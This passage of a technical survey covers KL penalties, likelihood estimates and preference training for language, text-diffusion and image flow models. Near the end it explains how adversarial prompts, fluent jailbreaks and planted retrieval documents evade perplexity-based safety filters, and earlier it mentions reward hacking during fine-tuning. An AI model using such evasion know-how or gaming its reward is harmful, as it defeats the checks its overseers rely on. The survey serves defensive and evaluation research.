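*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) provides evidence for the second expectation. It compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers. Models that learned a new task by reinforcement learning forgot less of what they could do before, even though these runs had no KL penalty. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task alone. A quadratic curve in this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy digit classifier and 71% in a language model with 3 billion parameters. For the toy classifier,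 Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would move the model least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the distance seems to matter more than the training method.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation across its models, methods and datasets was 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. All these fits come from models whose output probabilities can be computed exactly.

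The forgetting studies also measure the divergence in the opposite direction from the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, and training cuts one of them to 0.1%. The penalty uses $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$, which is then 0.685 nats and can't exceed 0.693 even if the answer vanishes. The reverse divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p)$, is 2.76 nats and grows without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero. So even an exact KL penalty protects variety only weakly.

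### From velocities to paths

Since the output divergence is out of reach for an image model, developers penalise the difference between the velocities that the trained and reference networks predict:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2\right].$$

This penalty is nearly universal. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that many fine-tuning methods, including Flow-GRPO, reduce to one squared-error objective anchored to the reference model.

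The link to KL divergence comes from the random sampler, because at each step the two models draw from bell curves with the same width $s$ but different centres. The KL divergence between two such curves is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2s^2$. For the flow sampler described earlier, with noise level $\sigma_t$ and step size $\Delta t$, this gives

$$D_{\text{step}}=\tfrac12\,g_t^2\,\lVert v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2\,\Delta t,\qquad g_t=\frac{1}{\sigma_t}+\frac{1-t}{2t}\,\sigma_t.$$

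The factor $g_t$ has two terms because the velocity enters twice, once in the movement itself and once in the correction for the added noise. Passaro and colleagues note that summing over the steps and averaging over the trained model's paths gives the path divergence, the upper bound on the output divergence introduced earlier.

The bound is useless in the following case. The reference model starts at 0 and takes two random steps, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The trained model differs only in its step means, which are +1 for the first step and −1 for the second. Each step contributes $1^2/2=0.5$ nats, so the path divergence is 1 nat. But the shifts cancel, so both models' outputs follow the same bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2, and the output divergence is 0.

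If both of the trained model's steps have mean +1, the path divergence is still 1 nat, but the outputs now centre on 2 instead of 0, so the output divergence is also 1 nat. The path penalty is therefore the same for this model as for one whose output distribution hasn't changed.

Because the path divergence is an upper bound on the output divergence, keeping the first small guarantees that the second is small too. But the penalty also applies to harmless changes, which alter the path and not the images, so training gives up reward to avoid them. A developer who loosens the penalty to recover that reward can't tell whether it will allow more of these harmless changes or let the images change as well.

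Many implementations drop the weights and so lose even the guarantee. With the usual noise schedule, $\sigma_t=\alpha\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, the correct weight is proportional to $(1-t)/t$, so a velocity difference at $t=0.1$, when the image is almost finished, should count 81 times as much as one at $t=0.9$. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, set the weight to 1 throughout for simplicity. The resulting penalty still discourages change, but it no longer equals the KL divergence between paths and is not guaranteed to bound the divergence between images.

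### Why a path penalty can aim at the wrong images

Even with the right weights and perfect training, a path penalty can lead to the wrong output distribution. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, traced the error to the starting noise. The sampler always draws this noise $z$ from the same bell curve, and fine-tuning changes only what happens afterwards. The best model under the penalty therefore tilts the outputs separately for each starting noise:

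$$p^{*}(x\mid z)=\frac{1}{Z(z)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid z)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

The correct tilt has a single constant $Z$ for all images. Here each starting noise has its own $Z$, so probability can't move from starting noises that lead to poor images to starting noises that lead to good images. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the initial value function bias.

Take the earlier example in which half the reference model's outputs earn a reward of 1 and half earn 0, with $\beta=0.5$. The correct tilt raises the better half to 88%. What a path penalty does depends on how much the starting noise determines:

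| Influence of the starting noise in the reference model | Share of good outputs after training |
|---|---|
| Decides the output completely | 50% |
| Half the noises give a good output 90% of the time, the others 10% | 72% |
| None | 88% |

The first row is the deterministic sampler. Its noise level is zero, so $1/\sigma_t$ is infinite and any change in velocity incurs an infinite penalty. The best model is therefore the reference model itself.

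The bias can also distort the mix of good images. Suppose half the starting noises always lead to a cat, and the other half lead to a dog or a blur equally often. Cats and dogs get a reward of 1, and blurs get 0. The reference model makes twice as many cats as dogs, and the correct tilt keeps that ratio, giving 64% cats and 32% dogs. With the path penalty, cats stay at 50% and dogs rise to 44%, even though cats and dogs get the same reward.

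Language models don't have this problem because they have no starting noise. By the same reasoning, masked text diffusion models don't have it either, because they always start from the same row of blanks.

For image models, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved that the remedy is a particular amount of noise. An earlier solution had trained a second generative model to choose the starting noise. Theirs only fixes the noise schedule during fine-tuning, which for the flow models described here works out as

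$$\sigma_t=\sqrt{\frac{2t}{1-t}},$$

or $\alpha=\sqrt2$ in the usual schedule. So much fresh noise enters along the way that the finished image keeps no trace of the starting noise, hence the name "memoryless". In the ideal case, the path to a given image is then the ordinary noising process run backwards, which is the same for both models. Only the difference between outputs remains, and the path divergence equals the output divergence.

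This choice also gives the smallest penalty for a given change of velocity. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 makes the penalty about 50 times larger, even though an ideal model produces the same images at any $\alpha$. A KL figure from an image-training run therefore means little without its noise schedule.

The remedy has practical drawbacks. The formula gives infinite noise at $t=1$, so *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) clips the noise near the start and takes smaller steps. But *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) notes that training with any other schedule ties the model to that schedule when it generates images. After memoryless training, developers can go back to a fast deterministic sampler. Adjoint Matching itself also needs a differentiable reward, which rules out rewards such as an object detector's count.

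*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) avoids penalising the path. The reference model generates images, a filter keeps the better ones, and ordinary training fits the new model to them. If the filter accepts an image with probability $e^{(r(x)-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, the accepted images follow the correct tilted distribution exactly. In the two-output example, the filter keeps every good image and 13.5% of the bad ones, so 88% of the accepted images are good. This method doesn't require computing the model's probability of generating any image. But when the penalty is weak or success is rare, the filter rejects most of the samples, so practical versions keep a fixed share of the best. Anil and colleagues showed that these versions also solve a KL-penalised problem exactly, though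 with a reshaped reward.

### Comparing the images themselves

Another approach replaces KL divergence with a distance that needs only samples. In October 2026, Passaro and colleagues added such distances to the reward and kept the velocity penalty for stability.

One of these distances is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let $k(x,y)$ be a measure of similarity between two images, let $x$ and $x'$ be independent samples from the trained model $p$, and let $y$ and $y'$ be samples from the reference model. Then

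$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

This measure compares the similarity within each set of images with the similarity between the sets. For suitable choices of the similarity function $k$, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Passaro and colleagues base the similarity on the ordinary distance between images, raised to the power $b=1.75$. They measure it in the compressed representation the model already uses, so they need no feature encoder.

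A distance between distributions belongs to a whole set of images, whereas reinforcement learning needs a score for each one. The solution is to ask how fast the distance would fall if the model produced a given image slightly more often. For MMD, the answer is

$$r_{\text{MMD}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\left[\lVert x-x'\rVert^{b}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\lVert x-y\rVert^{b}\right].$$

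An image scores well if it is far from the trained model's other images and close to the reference model's. The one-dimensional model from earlier used to produce +5 and −5 equally often and now always produces +5. With $b=1$, another +5 scores $0-5=-5$, while a −5 scores $10-5=+5$, so the missing output scores 10 higher than the common one.

The Fréchet distance compares only the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the images' feature vectors:

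$$\text{FD}=\lVert\mu_p-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_p+\Sigma_{\text{ref}}-2\left(\Sigma_{\text{ref}}^{1/2}\,\Sigma_p\,\Sigma_{\text{ref}}^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right).$$

In one dimension, this is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. It therefore can't distinguish a model that produces only +5 and −5, equally often, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Computed on features from Inception-v3, an image classifier, it is the widely used Fréchet inception distance (FID).

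A third version does not use the reference model and instead rewards images that differ from other images for the same prompt. It measures this difference with DreamSim, a feature encoder trained to match human judgements of similarity.

Passaro and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open flow model, on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Their baseline was RAM, a fast training method with a velocity penalty. Because reward hacking grows as training continues, they compared models at the first checkpoint that reached a given score. They generated 64 images per prompt. They measured drift as the FID between these images and the original model's images, and diversity as the average DreamSim distance between pairs of images.

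| Model | GenEval | FID from the untrained model | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | – | 0.302 |
| RAM, velocity penalty only | 0.96 | 119.9 | 0.174 |
| With MMD | 0.96 | 110.8 | 0.196 |
| With Fréchet distance | 0.96 | 112.0 | 0.193 |
| With DreamSim diversity | 0.96 | 114.5 | 0.225 |

All three additions reduced drift and increased diversity by more than the spread between the three random seeds, but they restored only 15% to 40% of the diversity RAM had lost. The FID values are much higher than usual because each comes from small sets of images for a single prompt, so they are useful only for comparing models within the experiment. On a second task, rendering legible text, MMD and the Fréchet distance cut drift from about 137 to between 121 and 125.

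A stronger velocity penalty could not have achieved the same result. Of the four strengths that Passaro and colleagues tried on GenEval, only $\beta=2$ reached 0.96 with all three seeds. At $\beta=4$, every run peaked between steps 170 and 240 and then declined.

The new terms add 3–9% to the time for each training step, and training also needs more steps. Reaching a GenEval score of 0.95 took roughly 40–60% longer than with RAM at the same $\beta$, or 7–24% longer than with RAM at $\beta=3$, the strongest penalty that reached that score.

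The experiment shows that measuring the images helps, but not how much of RAM's loss came from the gap between paths and outputs, since nobody measured the KL divergence between outputs. The DreamSim version, which doesn't compare against the reference model, preserved the most variety, so part of the benefit may come simply from rewarding variety. Passaro and colleagues tested only images. They note that staying close to the pretrained model also preserves its biases. Developers also have to tune the weight of the new term together with $\beta$.

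They also found that in the first 30 steps of training with a weak penalty, the average score from ImageReward, a model of human preferences, rose from 0.84 to 1.12 on the GenEval prompts, while diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179. Monitoring that relies on scoring images one at a time would miss this loss of diversity.

### When the velocity penalty helps

Despite its faults, the velocity penalty can prevent serious damage to image quality. Zhu and colleagues compiled results for Flow-GRPO trained on GenEval with and without the penalty, and both versions scored 0.95 on GenEval. On a separate set of prompts, the ImageReward score was 0.87 for the untrained model, 1.03 with the penalty and 0.44 without it. A general aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.25 with the penalty and to 4.93 without it. Because the GenEval scores were equal, learning less does not explain the penalised model's better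 results.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) penalises only images whose reward appears misleading, since in principle only those need the penalty. It ranks each image within its batch by the training reward and by two other reward models, then penalises those that rank much higher under the training reward than under the others. Penalising about 10% of the images was enough to avoid most of the damage, and training ran as fast as with no penalty.

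Their GenEval results after 2,000 steps show the trade-off. HPSv3 is another model of human preferences, and none of the runs trained on it. The diversity score is the average distance between image features.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| Selective penalty | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
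| Selective penalty and diversity bonus | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The selective penalty left HPSv3 well below its starting value, so "enough" is somewhat generous. The comparison is also less clean than that of Passaro and colleagues, because the run with the penalty on every image had learned much less by step 2,000. But the penalty clearly slows learning, and it can block new abilities. In one test, He and colleagues trained models to draw up to nine objects and then asked for ten. Without this training, the model succeeded 1% of the time. Training raised that to 9% with a strong penalty, 28% with no penalty and 38% with GARDO.

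GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current one whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps. This speeds up training but removes any fixed limit on the total drift. Suppose the model's output is a bell curve of variance 1, and the reference resets each time the curve has moved by 1, a divergence of 0.5 nats. After ten resets, the curve has moved by 10 and its divergence from the original is 50 nats, although its divergence from the current reference never exceeded 0.5. In a related experiment, Zhu and colleagues let a moving reference follow the model too quickly while training it to render text, and the images degenerated into plain words on flat backgrounds. Anyone who resets the reference should keep the original model and measure the distance from it separately.

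### The same gap in reasoning models

Language models that reason before answering also have many paths to the same result. The path and the output coincide only if the output is the whole text, and users often care only about the final answer. With $z$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer, the divergence splits just as it does for images:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{whole text})=D_{\text{KL}}(\text{answer})+\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(z\mid y)\right].$$

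Suppose the reference model has two equally likely phrasings at each of 100 points in its reasoning, and training makes the model always choose the first. If the distribution of answers stays the same, its KL divergence from the reference is 0, but the divergence of the whole text is $100\log 2$, about 69 nats. Changes in wording may therefore use up most of the KL budget for such a model.

Language models that reason before answering differ from image models in two ways. First, they do not start from random noise, so a penalty on the whole text still tilts the answers correctly, provided the reward depends only on the answer. Second, a developer may want to penalise changes in the reasoning, because people read it to check what the model is doing. Hardly anyone has a similar reason to preserve the half-finished states of an image.

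## Preference and reward training without exact probabilities

Like the KL penalty, the standard methods for training a language model from preferences or rewards use probabilities. They compare the probability of the same answer under two models. Developers can compute this comparison exactly for autoregressive models, but can usually only estimate it for diffusion and flow models. Errors in the estimate affect both what the model learns and what the developer can report.

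### The ratio in language-model training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where people preferred one answer, $y_w$, to the other, $y_l$. It starts from the exponential tilt, the best model under a KL penalty. Solving the tilt for the reward gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{p^{*}(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

Both answers have the same $Z$, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. What remains is the margin:

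$$m=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$ is the implied probability that a person would choose $y_w$. Before training, the two models are identical, so the margin $m$ is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and its relative GRPO use a different ratio, $\rho=p_\theta/p_{\text{old}}$, where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that generated the current batch of answers. Generating answers is slow, so developers often make several updates on one batch, and after the first update the answers come from an outdated model. The ratio reweights them to correct for this. It also limits how far the model moves, because each answer with advantage $A$ contributes

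$$\min\left(\rho A,\;\text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, an above-average answer stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and a below-average answer stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. The trust region is the range within which the model may move. If developers make only one update per batch, the ratio of new to old probability is always 1, so clipping never takes effect. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) calls this a structural failure and proposes a trust region that needs no probabilities from the old model.

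The ratio takes little compute to calculate for an autoregressive model, because one pass of the network over a finished answer gives every token's probability and therefore the answer's exact log-probability.

Even here, small errors in the probabilities can make training collapse. Developers often generate answers with one program and train with another, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, computed the ratio from the generating program's probabilities alone. The gap between the two programs' log-probabilities grew sharply, entropy dropped to zero and the reward crashed. Discarding extreme ratios only delayed the collapse until about step 2,700. Taking the numerator from the training program instead kept the gap near zero, and the reward kept rising.

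### What noise does to a ratio

Suppose an estimated log-ratio equals the true value plus zero-mean Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. Exponentiating it to get the ratio turns an error of +1 into a factor of 2.72 and an error of −1 into a factor of 0.37, and these average to more than 1. The average estimated ratio is therefore too high by a factor of $e^{s^2/2}$, which is 1.65 at $s=1$ and 7.4 at $s=2$.

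Clipping stops the largest ratios from dominating, but it also acts on noise in the estimates. If the model has not changed, every true ratio is 1, yet with $s=1$, 84% of the estimates fall outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. If half the answers are above average, clipping then removes about 42% of all contributions at random.

Errors in the estimated margin also distort a preference loss. At a true margin of 0, an error of +2 lowers the loss to 0.13 and an error of −2 raises it to 2.13. If both are equally likely, the average loss is 1.13 instead of 0.69, although the model is no worse. DPO also gives each pair a weight of $1-\sigma(m)$, so pairs the model already ranks correctly count for less. At a true margin of 3 the weight should be 0.05, but with equally likely errors of ±2 it averages 0.14, so pairs the model has already learned keep influencing training more than they should.

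### Text diffusion: sampled bounds and one-step guesses

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to a masked text diffusion model in *LLaDA 1.5* by replacing each log-probability with its ELBO. The margin then contains four ELBOs, each an average over randomly masked copies of an answer. They proved that noise in the margin biases the loss by at most the noise's standard deviation. To reduce the noise, they used more masked copies, gave each copy its own masking fraction, and used the same masks for the trained and reference models. With shared masks, an unlucky mask shifts both models' ELBOs in the same direction, so most of the error cancels.

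They tested these choices by training LLaDA-8B-Instruct on 350,000 preference pairs. GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, and Arena-Hard tests open-ended chat.

| Masked copies per answer | Same masks for both models | Variance of the margin | Variance of the gradient | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 10.0 |
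| 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4 | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 | No | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

Going from one copy to eight tripled the gain on GSM8K, from 1.5 points to 4.7, but took about eight times the computation. In the last row, which used separate masks, the margin had a standard deviation of 47, too noisy to be a useful measurement, yet the model still improved on GSM8K and had the best Arena-Hard score. One likely reason is that each pair's weight stays between 0 and 1 however extreme the margin is, so the gradient was less noisy than with a single copy. The model's HumanEval score fell below the starting model's, but only by about four of the test's 164 problems.

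More copies reduce the noise but not the gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability. In the earlier two-token example, the model produces the text with probability 0.4 in one order and 0.1 in the other, so the true probability is 0.25, but the bound gives 0.2. If training changes the probability to 0.25 in both orders, the true probability stays the same but the bound rises to 0.25. The estimated ratio is then 1.25, which is enough to trigger a clip at 1.2, even though the true ratio is 1. Zhu and colleagues regard this gap as negligible in a well-trained model. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *GDSD* and, like Turok and colleagues, object that the bound describes a different sampler from the one in use.

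Computation is a bigger problem in reinforcement learning, because every update needs new likelihood estimates for newly generated answers. LLaDA's likelihood estimate averages over 128 masked copies of the answer. *d1* (Zhao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a single pass instead. It masks the whole answer and a random part of the prompt, takes the model's probability for each answer token, and treats the tokens as independent. The random prompt masking makes the estimate vary slightly between updates, and in the paper's experiments this made it possible to reuse each batch for more updates.

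*DiFFPO* (2025) points out that the shortcut ignores how each token depends on tokens the model has already filled in. Suppose a model writes "she sells" or "they sell" with equal probability, and training raises "she sells" to 90%. The true ratio for "she sells" is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. With both words blanked out, each word's probability also rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so multiplying the two words' ratios gives $1.8^2$, or 3.24. If ten words always changed together, the estimated log-ratio would be ten times the true value.

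This crude estimate was still good enough to train with. Without any supervised fine-tuning beforehand, it raised LLaDA-8B-Instruct from 19.5% to 31.3% on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a target number from a few given ones, and from 76.7% to 79.8% on GSM8K, both with answers of 256 tokens. Later methods did much better. Tang and colleagues compiled the following averages over three answer lengths for the same model, with ESPO as the strongest of the ELBO methods on most tests:

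| Training method | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 18.7 | 75.9 |
| One-step estimate (d1) | 22.2 | 33.9 | 78.0 |
| ELBO ratio (ESPO) | 86.0 | 81.0 | 82.4 |
| No likelihood ratio (GDSD) | 89.4 | 83.1 | 85.4 |

The improvement from d1 to ESPO is too large to dismiss, but the estimator may not account for all of it, because the methods also differ in other ways and some of the figures come from earlier papers.

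GDSD, Tang and colleagues' own method, avoids estimating the probability of an answer. It masks part of a generated answer and uses the network's probabilities for the hidden tokens, which are available exactly. It then trains the network by least squares so that the change in these tokens' log-probability matches a multiple of the answer's advantage. GDSD leads ESPO by only two or three points on LLaDA. On another model, Dream-7B, it reached 81.3% on Sudoku, against 71.8% for ESPO. An adjustment that stops the network's raw scores from drifting raised GDSD's Sudoku result to 91.4%, but lowered its Countdown score on LLaDA. Other researchers keep the ELBO and try to make it less noisy, as in *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

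### Flow models: the path or the training loss

For flow models there are two common substitutes. Flow-GRPO uses the random sampler, whose steps have exact bell-curve densities, and computes a ratio for each step. The alternative takes the finished image $x_0$, adds noise $\epsilon$ to it, and uses the network's error in predicting the velocity as an ELBO. With one random time and one noise sample, the simplest version of the ratio is

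$$\hat\rho=\exp\left(\lVert v_{\text{old}}(x_t,t)-v\rVert^2-\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-v\rVert^2\right),\qquad v=\epsilon-x_0.$$

An image becomes more likely, by this measure, if the new network predicts its velocity better than the old one did.

*Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* compares the two on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval as the reward. The rows below all use the same training objective, a plain policy gradient without clipping. Guidance makes images follow the prompt more closely but doubles the compute needed for sampling.

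| Likelihood estimate | Sampler in training | GenEval | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Random | 0.92 | 4.55 | 0.83 |
| Path | Random, with guidance | 0.95 | 5.12 | 1.15 |
| ELBO | Random | 0.90 | 5.03 | 0.75 |
| ELBO | Deterministic | 0.96 | 5.33 | 1.19 |

From the paper's table, I think the ELBO's main advantage is that it also works with a deterministic sampler, which needs about 10 steps instead of 40. The paper concludes that the ELBO is the dominant factor in successful training, but with the same random sampler and no guidance, the ELBO did slightly worse than the path estimate on GenEval. The timings fit my reading. Training with the ELBO reached a GenEval score of 0.95 faster than Flow-GRPO did, by a factor of 1.24 with the random sampler and 4.68 with the deterministic one. The choice of objective also mattered more than the paper suggests, since changing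 it raised the ELBO's score with the random sampler from 0.90 to 0.96.

The same study tried three ways of weighting the noise levels in the ELBO, each with one random time and with many. Four of the six versions trained stably. The other two used the weight $(1-t)/t$, which comes from deriving the bound on the image's likelihood. This weight is 99 at $t=0.01$ and 0.01 at $t=0.99$, so an estimate from one random time depends heavily on which time is drawn. The stable versions use other weights, so their "likelihood" is better understood as a training signal than as an estimate of the image's log-probability.

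*V-GRPO* (2026) also reports unstable training from a naive ELBO ratio and suggests a similar cause: the loss varies greatly with the diffusion time, so independent draws for each image hide the real differences between images. A faster estimator does not prevent diversity collapse either. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) applied two ELBO methods to a four-step image generator, and both showed clear signs of collapse. However, both methods were designed for models that take many steps, so this test goes beyond their intended use.

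### Why clipping may not hold a flow model in place

The per-step ratio in Flow-GRPO has no estimation error, yet it is still a poor guide to how far the model has moved. Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, explain why. Let training shift the centre of a step's bell curve by $\delta$, and let $s$ be the width of the curve. The old model produced the next state by adding noise $s\epsilon$ to the old centre, so the log-ratio is

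$$\log\rho=\frac{\epsilon\cdot\delta}{s}-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2s^2}.$$

The first term is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the two curves. The second term is $-D$. At $D=0.5$, the log-ratio has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, but clipping the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2 limits the log-ratio to between −0.22 and 0.18.

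If the shift is unrelated to the noise in a particular image, one can work out how often the clip acts:

| KL divergence of the step | Above-average images clipped | Below-average images clipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 16% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 61% |
| 2 | 14% | 81% |

The clip acts on about the same fraction of above-average images at a divergence of 2 as at 0.02, so a developer watching that fraction could miss a hundredfold increase in divergence. Clipping also removes an image's contribution to the update without pulling the model back, and the remaining images can push it further.

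For exact bell curves, the mean ratio is always one and the median falls to $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the divergence, although Ping and colleagues describe the mean as falling below one. For a whole path with a divergence of 50 nats, only about 3 samples in 10 million have a ratio above 1, and these rare samples keep the mean at one. In any realistic batch, nearly every ratio is close to zero. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that the typical ratio shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions when the divergence grows in proportion to that number. Methods such as Flow-GRPO avoid the problem by treating each step separately.

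Flow-DPPO replaces the clip with a limit on the KL divergence, $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/2s^2$, which requires no sampling and almost no extra computation because training already produces both centres. It blocks an image's contribution at a step when the divergence exceeds a threshold and the ratio indicates that the update would move the model further away. It never blocks updates that appear to bring the model back. When Ping and colleagues removed this exception, training collapsed.

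They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 model on several rewards at once, including GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval. The last column gives their measure of KL divergence from the pretrained model, in thousandths.

| Model | Method | GenEval2 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Before training | 12.4 | – |
| | Flow-GRPO | 39.9 | 3.81 |
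| | Flow-DPPO | 48.1 | 2.49 |
| FLUX.2 | Before training | 25.4 | – |
| | Flow-GRPO | 46.8 | 0.79 |
| | Flow-DPPO | 57.7 | 0.49 |

Flow-DPPO scored higher and drifted less than the clipped methods. With two rounds of updates per batch, the clipped methods levelled off or got worse, while Flow-DPPO kept improving. But with a different noise schedule and GenEval2 as the only reward, the FLUX.2 model drifted further with Flow-DPPO (0.68) than with clipping (0.24).

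The new rule also cannot guarantee that the model stays within the threshold. It can act only after the model has crossed it, and it still uses the noisy ratio to judge the direction of an update, which Ping and colleagues acknowledge is a heuristic. The exact divergence is calculated at a denoising step, so it measures change along the denoising path rather than in the finished images.

### Reporting the error in safety training

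*SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) uses such figures in a safety argument. It trains an image model to avoid unsafe content and monitors the average of $\rho-1-\log\rho$, a standard estimate of KL divergence. The estimate stayed below 0.05, which the paper presents as confirmation that the model did not drift.

That conclusion needs more support. If the log-ratio had noise with a standard deviation of only 0.3, the formula would give 0.046 for a model that had not changed. The paper is also unclear about what $\rho$ compares. It says the comparison is with the reference model, but calls $\rho$ the importance ratio, which in PPO and GRPO normally compares the model with the version that generated the latest batch. If $\rho$ has its usual meaning here, the figure covers only the most recent updates, and the total drift could be far larger, as it can when developers keep resetting the reference model.

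Noisy estimates can also make preference margins misleading. Suppose a text diffusion model prefers the safe answer by a true margin of 1 on every test pair. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 2, only 69% of them will be positive, and a developer may conclude that training failed on almost a third of the pairs. Averaging 16 independent estimates per pair raises the share to 98%. The mean margin over a thousand pairs is far less sensitive to noise, because independent errors largely cancel. Neither kind of averaging removes any gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability.

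A developer who reports a trust region or a preference margin for such a model should therefore report its error too. The developer should repeat the estimate with fresh random masks or noise and report the spread, along with the number of samples, the weighting and the sampler. The developer should also check the units. For example, Flow-DPPO's formula divides the squared shift by $2s^2$, but its published algorithm omits the division, so readers can't tell whether its threshold is in nats without knowing which version the code uses.

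Repeating an ELBO estimate shows how noisy it is, but detecting bias requires an exact value for comparison. For masked text models that fill each position once by a fixed rule, the developer can get exact values by replaying the generation of a few hundred answers, then measure how far the ELBO margin is from the true margin on the safety data itself.

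## Likelihood as an alarm for unusual inputs

Training raises the likelihood that a model assigns to its training data. Because probabilities add up to one, training must also lower the likelihood of other inputs, so an input with low likelihood should be unlike the training data. In 1994 Christopher Bishop suggested fitting a model to ordinary inputs and distrusting any new input whose likelihood falls below a threshold. This method appeals to people who work on safety because it requires no examples of what might go wrong.

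### Perplexity filters on prompts

For language models, the alarm is a perplexity filter. Some attackers search by computer for a string that makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, and the string often looks like gibberish. Suppose an ordinary request of 40 tokens has a perplexity of 20, and the attacker adds 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000. The whole prompt then has a perplexity of about 126, so a filter with a threshold of 100 would stop it.

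Recent tests support perplexity filters only against gibberish. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), discarding the prompts with the highest perplexity removed many machine-optimised strings but almost no fluent adversarial prompts. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity filter at five thresholds on 3,000 records of fluent adversarial prompts. The filter flagged none of them, although 346 of the attacks succeeded. The filter's designers had warned that it misses prompts written by people.

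Hostile text can even be more predictable than ordinary text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured the perplexity of misleading documents planted in the collection that a question-answering system searches. On one dataset, the planted documents clustered around a perplexity of 12.2, with a standard deviation of 2.1, while the clean documents had a mean of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1.

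The usual score for such an alarm is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the alarm ranks a random unusual input as more suspicious than a random normal one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the alarm tends to rank normal inputs as more suspicious than unusual ones. Perplexity scored 0.548 on this dataset and 0.760 on another.

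### Photographs and house numbers

For images, the alarm can fail completely. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow is a normalizing flow, an older design than the flow models described earlier. It turns an image into noise through a stack of invertible layers, so the exact log-density can be computed quickly. They tested the model on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

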